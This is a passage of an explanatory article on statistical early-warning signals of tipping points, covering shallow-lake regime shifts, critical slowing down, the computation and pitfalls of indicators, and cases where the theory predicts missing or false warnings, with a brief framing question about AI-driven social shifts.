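# Early-warning signals of critical transitions, and whether they could detect regime shifts caused by AI

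## Regime shifts, tipping points and the idea of a warning

Early-warning signals are statistical changes in a system's fluctuations that researchers look for ahead of a sudden and lasting shift. Researchers have studied them mainly in ecology and climate science, with some work in medicine and finance. A lake or reef may change little for years while the conditions around it slowly worsen, then change a great deal in a short time. Research teams had studied Caribbean coral reefs for decades, yet according to Scheffer and Carpenter's *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (2003), no researcher foresaw that algae would overgrow the vast majority of them. If such a shift leaves traces in the data beforehand, people could act on them.

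### A lake with two states

Shallow lakes are perhaps the best-documented example of a regime shift, according to *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011). Most of them once had clear water and abundant underwater plants. Then nutrients, mainly phosphorus, began to wash in from farmland and towns and feed the floating algae. The water often stays clear as the nutrients build up, instead of gradually getting murkier, until at some level the lake turns turbid and most of the plants disappear.

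The explanation centres on a feedback between plants and water clarity, which Scheffer et al. (1993) described. Plants help to clear the water by taking up nutrients, holding down sediment and sheltering *Daphnia*, the water fleas that graze on algae, from fish. Turbid water cuts off the light that plants need, and without plants, fish eat the *Daphnia* and stir up mud as they feed on the bottom. Each condition therefore sustains itself, and over a middle range of nutrient levels the same lake can be either clear or turbid.

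The lake has two stable states, clear and turbid, and returns to whichever it is in after a small disturbance. Populations rise and fall all the time even in a stable state, so Scheffer and Carpenter prefer the word "regime". A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves, whatever the cause. The inflow of nutrients is the driver, the condition whose change pushes the lake towards a threshold. A driver must lie outside the system, or at least change much more slowly than the system does. The collapse of vegetation in the Sahara some 5,000 years ago may have taken a century, but the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it was much slower.

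A common way to picture this is as a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position is the state of the lake, and the floor of each valley is a stable state. The whole valley, up to the hilltop that divides it from the next one, is that state's basin of attraction, and a ball that starts anywhere in it rolls back to the same floor. As nutrients build up, the clear-water valley becomes narrower and shallower but its floor hardly moves, so someone who measures only the average clarity of the water sees little sign of trouble. Eventually the valley flattens out and the ball rolls into the turbid-water valley. The nutrient level at which this happens is a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further change sets off a large, self-reinforcing one.

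The same thing can be put in one equation, which Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, offer as a minimal model:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

The variable x represents turbidity (strictly, the nutrients suspended in floating algae), a is the inflow of nutrients, and b is the rate at which the lake gets rid of them. The last term is recycling within the lake, which has a maximum rate r and increases around the level h, with the exponent p setting how steeply. The lake is in equilibrium when gains from inflow and recycling equal losses. Plotted against x, the losses form a straight line and the gains an S-shaped curve, and the two cross either once or three times. They can cross three times only if the S is somewhere steeper than the line. The outer crossings are then the clear and turbid states, and the middle one is an unstable state,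 the hilltop of the landscape. As the inflow grows, the whole S rises until the clear and unstable states meet and vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

With b, r and h equal to 1 and p equal to 8, the clear state vanishes when the inflow a passes about 0.66, and turbidity climbs from about 0.77 to about 1.64. Cutting the inflow back to 0.6 barely lowers the turbidity, since the turbid state persists until a falls below about 0.39. This need to push the driver back well beyond the original threshold is called hysteresis. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands showed hysteresis when its underwater meadows collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose, and returned only in the 1990s, when phosphorus was substantially lower than it had been at the collapse. In whole-lake experiments that Scheffer and colleagues describe, a drastic but temporary removal of fish brought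 lakes back to a lasting clear state without a cut in nutrients, provided the nutrient level was not too high.

The shallow lake should not be treated as typical, because deeper lakes may respond smoothly to the same nutrients. Capon et al. (2015) report the results of a working group that reviewed 135 papers on fresh waters, all with words for sudden or non-linear change in their titles or keywords. The group found little empirical evidence of shifts between alternative stable states, though the exceptions included some shallow lakes in temperate climates.

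### Routes to an abrupt shift

A critical transition is a regime shift that happens because the present state loses its stability when a slowly changing driver passes a threshold. Many regime shifts are not critical transitions. If a new sewage outfall doubles the nutrient inflow of a deep lake overnight, the lake may well change abruptly and permanently because the driver jumped, even though no stable state disappeared. A lake may also have a single stable state at every nutrient level and still respond very steeply around a particular level. On a graph of turbidity over time, either case can look just like a fold. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field records can give good hints of alternative stable states but never proof, and that a diagnosis also needs experiments and models.

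Dakos compares smooth change to an elastic band, which stretches a little further with each extra pull and regains its shape when released. In the landscape, the valley drifts sideways and the ball moves with it. Change can be abrupt when the ball stops tracking the valley in this way, and theorists distinguish three ways this can happen. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to identify which shifts a warning could precede.

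Loss of stability, the route of the critical transition, occurs when the valley disappears under the ball, as in the lake that slowly fills with nutrients. In noise-induced tipping, the valley remains, but a large random shock throws the ball over the hill. In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes so fast that the valley slides out from under the ball, which ends up on the wrong side of a hill even though a stable state existed throughout. No shock is needed, and a slower change of the same size would have done no harm.

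Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, show all three kinds of tipping in one simple model of the Earth's mean temperature, which balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat. For loss of stability, they switched off the noise and lowered one parameter by 0.0004 a year until the stable temperature disappeared. For noise-induced tipping, they held the parameters fixed and added noise. The temperature fluctuated normally for a long time, then jumped to the other state. For rate-induced tipping, they removed the noise again and moved two parameters together so that the stable and unstable temperatures never met. The temperature kept up with its moving equilibrium at a speed of 0.16 in their units but tipped at 0.18, and the critical speed was about 0.175.

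Real shifts tend to combine gradual change with a sudden shock. Gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had made Lake Apopka in Florida vulnerable long before 1947, when a hurricane wiped out its water plants and probably triggered the collapse of its water quality. A more resilient lake would have recovered, as a ball in a deep valley rolls back after a push. Scheffer and colleagues complain that attention goes to the triggering event and misses the underlying loss of resilience, which corresponds to the shrinking of the valley. This combination makes it harder to warn of a shift. As the valley shrinks, smaller shocks are enough to cause one, so it may come well before the threshold, at a time that depends on chance events such as storms.

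### What would count as a warning

An early-warning signal, in the strict sense, is a statistical change in a system's fluctuations that should, in theory, appear before a critical transition. The main one is critical slowing down, in which the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge because the valley's slopes have become shallower. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt change in the Earth system and in societies, adds the condition that the driver must change slowly enough for the system to stay close to its resting state. A lake near its threshold should then take longer to clear after each storm, its turbidity should swing more widely, and each week's reading should resemble the previous week's more than before.

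Looking for such changes means asking whether a series is stationary, which means that its mean, variance and other statistical properties stay the same over time. Turbidity readings from an undisturbed lake with a constant inflow are nearly stationary after adjusting for the seasons, so any ten years would have about the same average and spread as any other ten. Every early-warning signal is a form of nonstationarity, a change in these properties, but most such changes don't indicate an approaching transition. Variance also rises if storms get worse, or if the people taking the readings switch to a more sensitive instrument. The method works best where little is changing apart from the slow driver, a condition that is hard to meet outside a laboratory.

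Warning also differs from detection. Once the lake has turned, change-point detection can show from the turbidity record that its behaviour has changed, and roughly when. These methods identify the jump itself, so they need some data from during or after it, and they work whichever route the lake took. A warning has to come from the clear years, based on fluctuations around a level that has barely moved. A water authority that has a warning can still reduce the inflow in time. If it learns of the shift only afterwards, hysteresis may mean that it has to make a far larger and more expensive reduction.

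### Where the idea came from

The hope of a general warning is fairly recent. In their 2001 review, Scheffer and colleagues still wrote that catastrophic shifts typically arrive unannounced and that early-warning signals are hard to obtain. Some of the theory already existed. Dakos and colleagues trace it to Gilmore, who in 1981 described the signatures of catastrophic bifurcations in dynamical systems, and to the ecologist C. Wissel. In 1984 Wissel derived what he called a universal law for how the return time to equilibrium grows near a threshold. He proposed extrapolating measured return times to forecast where the threshold lies, and reported that preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers, microscopic water animals, agreed well with the theory. Few people followed this up. Dakos and colleagues searched the literature from 1960 to 2004 for work on warnings of tipping points and found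 11 publications, one of which concerned bifurcations.

Climate researchers took the idea up again. Held and Kleinen (2004), in *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting*, suggested measuring a system's smallest decay rate, the rate at which its most persistent disturbances die away, and watching whether it falls over time. They tried the method on a simulation of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. In 2006 Carpenter and Brock showed that variance rises near the threshold in a model of a lake. In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought this work together in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, which covered lakes, ancient climates, epileptic seizures and stock markets. The same literature search returned 887 publications from 2004 to April 2023.

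Much of the method's appeal was that it seemed to need neither an accurate model nor a record of many similar shifts. Predicting a threshold usually requires one or the other. Lakes are numerous enough to supply the record, but there is only one climate, and models of most complex systems are not good enough to locate a threshold. Critical slowing down occurs as a system approaches a bifurcation, "largely independently of the precise mechanism involved", as Scheffer and colleagues put it. In principle, an analyst could therefore detect that a system was nearing a threshold without understanding what kept it stable.

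They claimed less for the signals than later enthusiasts did. They recommended using them where there is already some reason to suspect a critical transition, to help judge whether it is becoming more likely, and warned that its timing would remain difficult to predict. They also pointed out that the same signals may appear, in weaker form, before a threshold that is steep but reversible. Much of the support came from simulations. Kefi and co-authors (2013) noted that the search for indicators had mostly used models that contain a catastrophic shift, in the hope that whatever preceded the shift in the model would also precede it in nature.

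An AI-driven regime shift would be a large, abrupt and lasting change in a social system, caused by the spread or growing ability of AI. For example, employers might stop hiring beginners for whole occupations, automated trading might make financial crashes routine, or the public might stop believing any recording or news report. Nobody knows whether such a change would come from a loss of stability, a shock, or a driver that changes too fast for the system to follow, and the chance of a warning depends on which it is.

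## Why recovery slows near a tipping point, and how the signals are computed

The slowing of recovery near a threshold follows from the simplest equation that contains a fold bifurcation:

dx/dt = m − x²

The variable x is the state of the system, and m is the distance left to the threshold. For the shallow lake, x would be the clarity of the water, and m the gap between the present inflow of nutrients and the inflow at which the clear state vanishes. The system rests where the right-hand side is zero, at x = √m and x = −√m. If x is slightly above √m, then x² exceeds m and x falls back, and if x is slightly below, it rises. So √m is the stable state, the floor of the valley. A small push away from −√m in either direction grows, so −√m is the hilltop. The two points meet at m = 0, which is the fold.

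To find how fast the system recovers, write x as √m + y, where y is a deviation from the stable state. The equation becomes

dy/dt = −2√m · y − y²

When y is small, y² is far smaller, and dropping it leaves dy/dt = λy, with λ = −2√m. A deviation then decays as exp(λt). The recovery time, 1/|λ|, is how long the deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Because λ goes to zero as m does, the recovery time grows without limit as the system approaches the threshold, an effect called critical slowing down. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, equate |λ| with the curvature of the valley floor, so recovery slows as the floor flattens.

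Few real systems obey this equation exactly. But by the centre manifold theorem, which Le Penru and colleagues cite, a system with many variables behaves like one of a few standard equations when it is close enough to a bifurcation. The equation above is the standard one for a fold. The lake model from the previous section gives an idea of how close the system has to be. With the same parameter values, the lake's clear state recovers at a rate of about 0.93 when the inflow is 0.5, 0.72 when it is 0.6 and 0.35 when it is 0.65. The rate reaches zero at an inflow of 0.66, so most of the slowing happens over the last few hundredths of the increase in inflow.

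### What slow recovery does to the fluctuations

The most direct test is to disturb the system and time its return. That takes a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back to normal, and the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues notes that real cases often lack one or the other. Researchers therefore usually infer the recovery rate from the small fluctuations that go on all the time. Adding random shocks of strength σ to the equation gives

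dy = λy dt + σ dW

where dW stands for white noise, a stream of shocks that are independent of one another. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In a short interval dt, recovery reduces the variance of y by 2|λ| times its present value, times dt, while the shocks add σ² dt. The two effects balance when

variance = σ² / (2|λ|)

For the autocorrelation, take two readings separated by an interval Δt. Recovery leaves a fraction exp(λΔt) of the first deviation, and the shocks that arrive in between have nothing to do with it. The correlation between the two readings is therefore

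lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(λΔt)

An analyst can also use this formula in reverse to estimate the recovery rate from data. The usual method is to fit a first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), model, in which each reading equals the previous one times a constant φ, plus a random term. The recovery rate is then λ = ln(φ)/Δt.

Suppose that someone measures the lake once a month while m falls steadily from 0.25 towards zero.

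| Share of the way to the threshold | m | λ (per month) | Recovery time (months) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 96% | 0.01 | −0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.0025 | −0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |

At the start, if a reading is 10 units above normal, the expected excess a month later is 3.7 units. Near the end, it is 9 units, and the variance is ten times its starting value. The signal comes late because λ depends on the square root of m. Three quarters of the way to the threshold, recovery takes only twice as long as at the start.

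The strength of the shocks, σ, appears in the formula for the variance but not in the one for the autocorrelation. Stronger shocks, such as worse storms, therefore raise the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged, which is why researchers prefer to see both indicators rise.

Both formulas describe an average, but a real system has only one history. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) averaged 10,000 simulated paths towards a fold and towards two other kinds of bifurcation, and the autocorrelation rose visibly in all three cases. In individual paths, the autocorrelation fluctuated so rapidly that it was much harder to interpret.

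### Flickering, skewness and spatial signals

Dropping y² is valid only while the shocks are small. Strong shocks can also produce flickering and skewness, two signals that the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues lists separately from those based on slowing down.

Flickering consists of brief jumps to the alternative state and back before the lasting shift. A shock has to carry the ball over the hilltop, and a later shock has to bring it back, so a system with weak disturbances will not flicker. The jumps become more frequent near the threshold because the hilltop is lower and closer. Flickering depends on the size of the shocks relative to the barrier between the valleys, not on how quickly the ball returns to the valley floor after a small push. Researchers have also looked for flickering in the monitoring records of a real lake, which a later section discusses.

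Flickering affects the indicators differently from slowing down. If a system spends a fraction p of its time in the alternative state, and the two states lie a distance d apart, the jumps alone contribute p(1 − p)d² to the variance. This contribution is greatest when the system spends equal time in each state, and it falls as the system spends more of its time in the new one. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, found this pattern in a simulated population under heavy grazing with strong noise. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then declined, while the autocorrelation was close to 1 and rose only weakly. They note that methods for detecting flickering are not, strictly speaking, early warnings, since the system has already changed state several times.

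Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of readings is. It can change near a threshold because the valley is steeper on one side than on the other. In the fold equation, the pull back towards the valley floor is m when the system is halfway from the stable state to the hilltop, and 3m at the same distance on the other side. Excursions towards the hilltop therefore last longer, which gives the readings a longer tail on that side. Small shocks produce little skewness, because for a deviation a hundredth as large the two pulls differ by only about 1%. λ does not capture the asymmetry because it measures only the curvature of the valley floor. Skewness may rise or fall before a transition, depending on whether the alternative state has a higher or lower value than the present one.

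Analysts can also look for slowing down across space. When each patch of a landscape recovers slowly, its neighbours have more time to influence it, so nearby patches become more alike (higher spatial autocorrelation) and differences across the whole landscape grow (higher spatial variance). These measures are useful where there are many places to compare but no long record of any one of them.

### From a record to a trend

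The 2012 guide by Dakos and colleagues sets out the procedure that most later studies follow. Their test case is a simulated resource, such as pasture, that collapses when the grazing rate passes about 2.6. They raised the rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, with weak noise, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. They then analysed the series as if they didn't know how it was generated, except that they cut it off just before the collapse, which is possible only in hindsight.

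The next step is to remove the trend. As grazing increases, the stable state declines, and a steady decline makes neighbouring readings more alike and spreads out the values within any stretch of the record. This would look like slowing recovery even if recovery had not slowed. Dakos and colleagues therefore smoothed the series with a moving weighted average, whose width was 10% of the series' length, and kept only the deviations from the smooth curve. A seasonal cycle needs to be removed for the same reason.

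The width of the smoother affects the result. A very narrow smoother follows the fluctuations and subtracts them along with the trend. When Dakos and colleagues tried narrow smoothers, the standard deviation sometimes fell over time, even though the resource was heading for collapse. A very wide smoother leaves part of the trend in the data. According to *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026), analysts seldom carry the error from this step through to their estimates of stability, despite clear evidence that the choice of method affects those estimates.

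The analyst then chooses a rolling window, a stretch of fixed length that moves along the record, and computes the indicator at each position. Dakos and colleagues used half the series, or 485 points. A short window gives erratic estimates, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommend at least 30 to 50 observations. A long window mixes early and late data, which blurs the change. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers who sampled every three days got somewhat similar results from windows of 6 and 15 days. With a 30-day window, many indicators fell over time instead of rising, but the researchers suspected these results were unreliable because that window left them only ten observations.

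Some researchers let the window grow from a fixed starting point instead. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, used expanding windows because results from rolling windows can be sensitive to the window's length. But in an expanding window, years of stable data can hide a late change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that rolling windows generally detect an imminent transition better, if the analyst chooses a suitable length.

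### Kendall's tau and the comparison with chance

Rolling windows turn the record into a new series of indicator values. The usual summary of its trend is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values:

τ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ sign(later value − earlier value)

The sum runs over all pairs, and n is the number of values. A pair counts as +1 if the later value is higher and −1 if it is lower. If the autocorrelation values are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for an unbroken fall to 1 for an unbroken rise. In the grazing simulation, τ was 0.94 for the autocorrelation of the detrended series.

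Tau depends only on the order of the values, not their size. An uninterrupted rise from 0.37 to 0.38 gives the same τ as one from 0.37 to 0.90. A high τ also doesn't show what caused the rise. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) simulated a system in which only the noise grew and there was no bifurcation. The variance had an average τ of 0.87, higher than the 0.78 in a model that was approaching a fold.

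Overlapping windows are a further problem because they share most of their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly, and this drift can easily resemble a trend. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 series at a constant grazing rate, so any trend was due to chance. A value of τ that exceeded 90% of the results with a window of 5% of the series exceeded only 60% with a window of half the series. Large values of τ therefore often arise by chance with the half-length window that Dakos and colleagues used and others have adopted as a convention.

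Recent studies still use such windows. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) takes the 720 minutes of road temperature before ice formed and moves a 360-minute window along them in 30-minute steps. This gives 13 indicator values, and each window shares 330 of its 360 minutes with the next.

The last step is to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a trend. Analysts generate surrogate series, which are artificial records that resemble the real one but whose statistical properties stay constant. Dakos and colleagues fitted a stationary linear model to the detrended data, generated 1,000 series from it and calculated the indicators for each in the same windows. With their chosen settings, at most 0.1% of the surrogates matched the trend in autocorrelation, compared with 7.3% for standard deviation and 80% for skewness. Only autocorrelation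 therefore gave a clear signal by the usual 5% standard, even though the simulation was certain to end in collapse.

The choice of surrogate also matters. Some methods scramble the record but preserve its overall pattern of fast and slow fluctuations, and others cut it into blocks and reshuffle them. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, note that scrambling, the most common method, may be a poor baseline when the record has gaps. Chen and colleagues recommend a quicker alternative, a modified Mann–Kendall test, which estimates the effect of overlapping windows from the original record and needs no surrogates. They also warn that when only 0.1% of surrogates match the trend, the result is often misread as a 99.9% chance of a transition. It means that a stationary linear process would rarely produce such a trend, and a system with steadily growing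 noise is not stationary either.

Every step involves a choice, and an analyst who reports only the most favourable combination of settings could find a signal in almost any data. A single result is therefore little evidence that a signal is robust. Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis over a range of windows and smoothers, and the rise in autocorrelation was significant for every combination. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of crashes in cryptocurrency futures, tests 39 combinations of settings for each variable and reports the share that give a significant rise as its main result.

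### Newer estimators

Several recent methods replace the window or the rank correlation. Du Plessis and colleagues describe Bayesian models that treat autocorrelation as a hidden quantity that varies over time. The models estimate a range of plausible paths for it, which shows how uncertain the trend is. Other methods estimate the recovery of several variables together, or correct for shocks that are correlated over time. Researchers have also trained neural networks on simulated series with and without tipping. These networks can warn earlier than traditional indicators, but are prone to false alarms on data unlike their training set.

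Another approach uses the shape of the fold. Since λ = −2√m, the square of the recovery rate is 4m, which should fall along a straight line if the driver moves at a steady pace. An analyst can extend this line to zero to estimate when the system will reach the threshold. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this method fails if the driver changes speed or turns back, if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover, or if the threshold is still too far away for the fold equation to apply.

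Masuda's method uses the variance, which for a fold should grow in proportion to 1/√m. It fits both an accelerating curve of this general type and a straight line to the variance, and gives a warning only when the curve fits much better at three successive values of the driver. It gave no warning in any of 100 runs of the growing-noise system for which Kendall's tau had given false warnings, and it detected at least 93% of the approaching bifurcations in each set of simulations. Its estimates of the threshold's location were much less reliable. Depending on the model, between 21% and 91% of them were off by no more than a tenth of the driver's full range. The simulations supplied 100 readings at each of up to 50 values of the driver, and Masuda did not test the method on real data.

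### What the derivation assumes

Du Plessis and colleagues remark that researchers don't always state the conditions all these calculations depend on, and often have no clear way to check them.

The driver must change slowly compared with the system's recovery. This condition is harder to meet near the threshold, because recovery slows there. In the worked example, x lags behind the falling stable state, which makes recovery faster than the formula predicts. To keep the error in the recovery rate below about 10% until recovery takes 5 months, m would have to take at least 50 years to decline from 0.25 to zero. Keeping the error that small until recovery takes 10 months would require a decline lasting more than 400 years. With a faster driver, recovery may still slow, but less than the table implies.

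The shocks must be small, and their strength and character must stay the same. In the worked example, the distance from the stable state to the hilltop shrinks from 1 to 0.1. If σ were 0.05, the formula would give a standard deviation of 0.11 in the last row, more than the distance to the hilltop, so the system would very probably have tipped before then. The shocks must also have a finite variance. If very large shocks are common enough, the measured variance never settles on a value, and *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) cautions that an analyst could mistake its jumps for a signal.

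For early-warning signals to work, the system must stay near an equilibrium, a single resting state to which it keeps returning. A population that cycles, or an ocean current that wanders for decades, has no such state, so analysts can learn little about recovery from its deviations from the average. The measured variable must also slow down near the threshold. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) models a particle with friction. The autocorrelation of the particle's position approaches 1 near the threshold, but the autocorrelation of its velocity does not.

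Finally, observations must be numerous and frequent enough to catch the recovery. If the lake in the example were measured once a year instead of once a month, the autocorrelation would be practically zero at the start, 0.09 when recovery takes 5 months, and only 0.30 when it takes 10. Chen and colleagues simulated 400 series with a rising grazing rate, then removed readings from them. With 2,000 readings, the values of τ were clearly shifted towards positive values. With 200 or fewer, they spread almost evenly around zero, as they would for random data. The series stopped well short of the threshold, and a closer approach would have been easier to detect, but even 200 monthly readings take almost 17 years to collect.

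## When theory predicts missing or misleading signals

Abrupt shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down often occur together, but they don't have to. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, draw them as three overlapping circles. Most research studies the area where all three overlap, in which a fold bifurcation causes an abrupt shift and recovery slows beforehand. Elsewhere, a system may shift without slowing down first, so the warning is missed, or it may slow down when no shift follows, which produces a false alarm. These errors come from the system's dynamics, so longer and cleaner records would not remove them.

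### Shifts caused by chance

In noise-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape and a run of shocks carries the ball over the hill. When the shocks are small compared with the hill, the average wait is roughly

wait = C · exp(ΔU / D)

Here ΔU is the height of the hill above the valley floor, D is the strength of the noise (σ²/2 in the earlier notation), and C depends on how sharply the floor and the hilltop curve. For the fold equation of the previous section with m held at 1, ΔU is 4/3 and C is π. The average wait is then about 2,500 time units if D is 0.2, and almost 2 million if D is 0.1. None of these quantities changes before the jump, so there is no reason to expect variance and autocorrelation to rise. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers disagree about whether the signals are useful for this kind of tipping.

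A single record may still appear to contain a signal. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) examines simulated systems that collapsed by chance. The excursion that ended in collapse often filled much of the last rolling window, which raised the variance and autocorrelation there even though recovery had not slowed. Anyone who studies only records that ended in collapse will therefore find such patterns too often. A later section reports the size of this error.

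A single large external disturbance can have the same effect as a series of small ones. Boettiger and colleagues cite lakes where an invasive floating fern and the weevils that eat it alternate between two states, depending on when floods occur. The shock may also strike a system that is already losing stability, as at Lake Apopka. Some researchers think a changing climate had already brought ecosystems close to a threshold when the Chicxulub meteor struck. In that case, slowing down might have preceded the mass extinction, but it would not have provided any information about the meteor.

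### Systems that never settle

The theory of critical slowing down assumes a resting state, which a chaotic system lacks. Its populations wander within a bounded region and never repeat. If conditions change, the edge of this region may touch the edge of the basin of attraction, and the system then eventually escapes. Mathematicians call this a crisis, and it can happen without any recovery rate first falling gradually to zero.

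In a model by Hastings and Wysham (2010), which Boettiger and colleagues describe, three species form a food chain and migrate among six patches of habitat. The carrying capacity (the population that the habitat can support) varies at random. While this variation is small, all three species persist in a chaotic but stable pattern. Slightly larger variation drives the top predator extinct, and the other two species switch to a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as the system approaches this point, so neither would provide a warning. In another model by Hastings and Wysham, a single species spreads across eight patches and switches between wild oscillations and regular cycles while every parameter, including the strength of the noise, stays the same.

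Variance can even fall as a transition approaches. Boettiger and colleagues reproduce a model by Schreiber in which predators feed on a fast-growing, chaotic prey population that cannot recover once it becomes too small. As predation nears the level at which the prey die out, the variance of the prey population falls while its autocorrelation rises. Variance can also fall without chaos. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, considers a basin of attraction that becomes narrower and steeper as conditions change. The system then recovers faster from each disturbance, so variance and autocorrelation both fall, even though the edge of the basin is closer.

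Some shifts happen long after their cause. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) lists long transients as a tipping mechanism. Just past a threshold, the old state no longer exists, but the system may change so slowly near where that state used to be that it still looks stable. An earlier Hastings model of coastal species with drifting larvae takes thousands of years to reach equilibrium. On the way, it can alternate between regular cycles and chaos, with each switch taking only a few years.

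### A driver that moves too fast

Rate-induced tipping can be worked through in one equation, which Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, take from earlier work by Ashwin and colleagues. With c for the driver, it is

dx/dt = (x + c)² − 1

The stable state is x = −c − 1 and the hilltop is x = −c + 1, so they are always 2 apart. The recovery rate at the stable state is always 2. Changing c therefore moves the whole landscape sideways without altering its shape.

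Now let c rise at a steady speed v, and write u = x + c for the ball's position relative to the moving landscape. The valley floor is at u = −1, the hilltop is at u = 1, and

du/dt = u² − 1 + v

If v is below 1, the ball settles at u = −√(1 − v), a little way up the side of the valley. At a speed of 0.75, for example, it trails at u = −0.5. If v is above 1, the right-hand side is positive for every u, so the ball keeps climbing and goes over the top.

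A real driver usually speeds up and then slows down. In Ritchie and Sieber's version, c rises from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, at a speed of ε·c·(3 − c). The critical value of ε is 4/3, which gives a top speed of 3. At this value the ball's path is u = 2c/3 − 1, as substitution confirms, so the ball leaves the valley floor when c leaves 0 and arrives at the hilltop as c reaches 3. The ball goes over the hilltop if ε is larger, and falls back if ε is smaller, even if c's speed exceeded 1 for a while.

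Because the valley never changes shape, Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect a signal. Recovery does slow, however, as the ball falls behind the valley floor. Near a position u, small deviations shrink at a rate of −2u, which is 2 at the floor, 1 at u = −0.5, and zero halfway to the hilltop, so the slowing is noticeable only once the ball is far behind.

Ritchie and Sieber measured how late the signal appears. They set ε to 1.25, just below the critical value, and added weak noise, so that only a chance push could tip the system. When the driver was moving fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. The risk of tipping peaked about 1.5 time units after the driver's fastest point, and by then both indicators had increased. So a signal does exist, but 1.5 units is only three times the system's ordinary recovery time. The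 driver had completed more than 99% of its rise when the risk peaked, so an observer who watched only the driver might have thought the danger was over. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution, which is equivalent to averaging over an unlimited number of runs. An analyst with one record would need a rolling window short enough to fit into those 1.5 units.

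### Measuring the wrong variable

Even before an ordinary fold, the measured variable may only weakly reflect the part of the system that is slowing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* treats the measured variable as a mixture of two independent components. One approaches a fold, and the other fluctuates steadily regardless of the driver. The variance of the mixture is the sum of the two variances, so a large steady component can hide the rising variance of the component approaching the fold.

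In the previous section's table, the variance of the lake's clarity had doubled by 75% of the way to the threshold and was five times its starting value by 96%. Suppose that each reading also picks up an unrelated fluctuation with ten times the lake's initial variance. The total variance, in multiples of that initial value, then rises from 11 at the start to 12 at 75% of the way and 15 at 96%. A 50% rise, the paper's illustrative level, would come 56% of the way to the threshold without the added fluctuation, but 98% of the way with it. Extrapolating from the combined readings produces a larger error. At 96% of the way, their variance is only 36% above its starting value, and an analyst who attributed all of it to the lake would conclude that the lake was less than halfway to the threshold. The lack of a clear signal is therefore not evidence that a threshold is far away.

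Whether warning signals appear also depends on which part of the system the shocks hit. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Boerlijst and others of a fish-like population with juveniles, adults and predators. When random shocks hit the juveniles alone, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse, but only in the number of juveniles. When identical shocks hit all three groups, no indicator rose. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) reports a similar problem in a five-variable model of cloud cover. Autocorrelation never trended upwards before tipping, and variance did so only for the fraction of sky covered by cloud.

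Monitoring a landscape at the wrong scale can also miss a coming shift. Some models represent dryland vegetation as patches, each with its own fold, that influence their neighbours. Below a certain rainfall, called the Maxwell point, a disturbance in one place spreads until it converts the whole landscape. The Maxwell point may be far from the rainfall at which an isolated patch would collapse, so the landscape can shift without recovery in individual patches slowing first.

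### Oscillating systems

A resting state can also become unstable through a Hopf bifurcation, in which disturbances around it start to oscillate with growing strength. If this leads straight to a large and lasting oscillation, the change is as abrupt as a fold. Autocorrelation may still give a warning. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, simulated one such case, a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, and the autocorrelation of both variables rose clearly beforehand.

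It misled them in a system with one fast and one slow variable:

dx/dt = (y − x²(1 + x)) / 0.01

dy/dt = c − x

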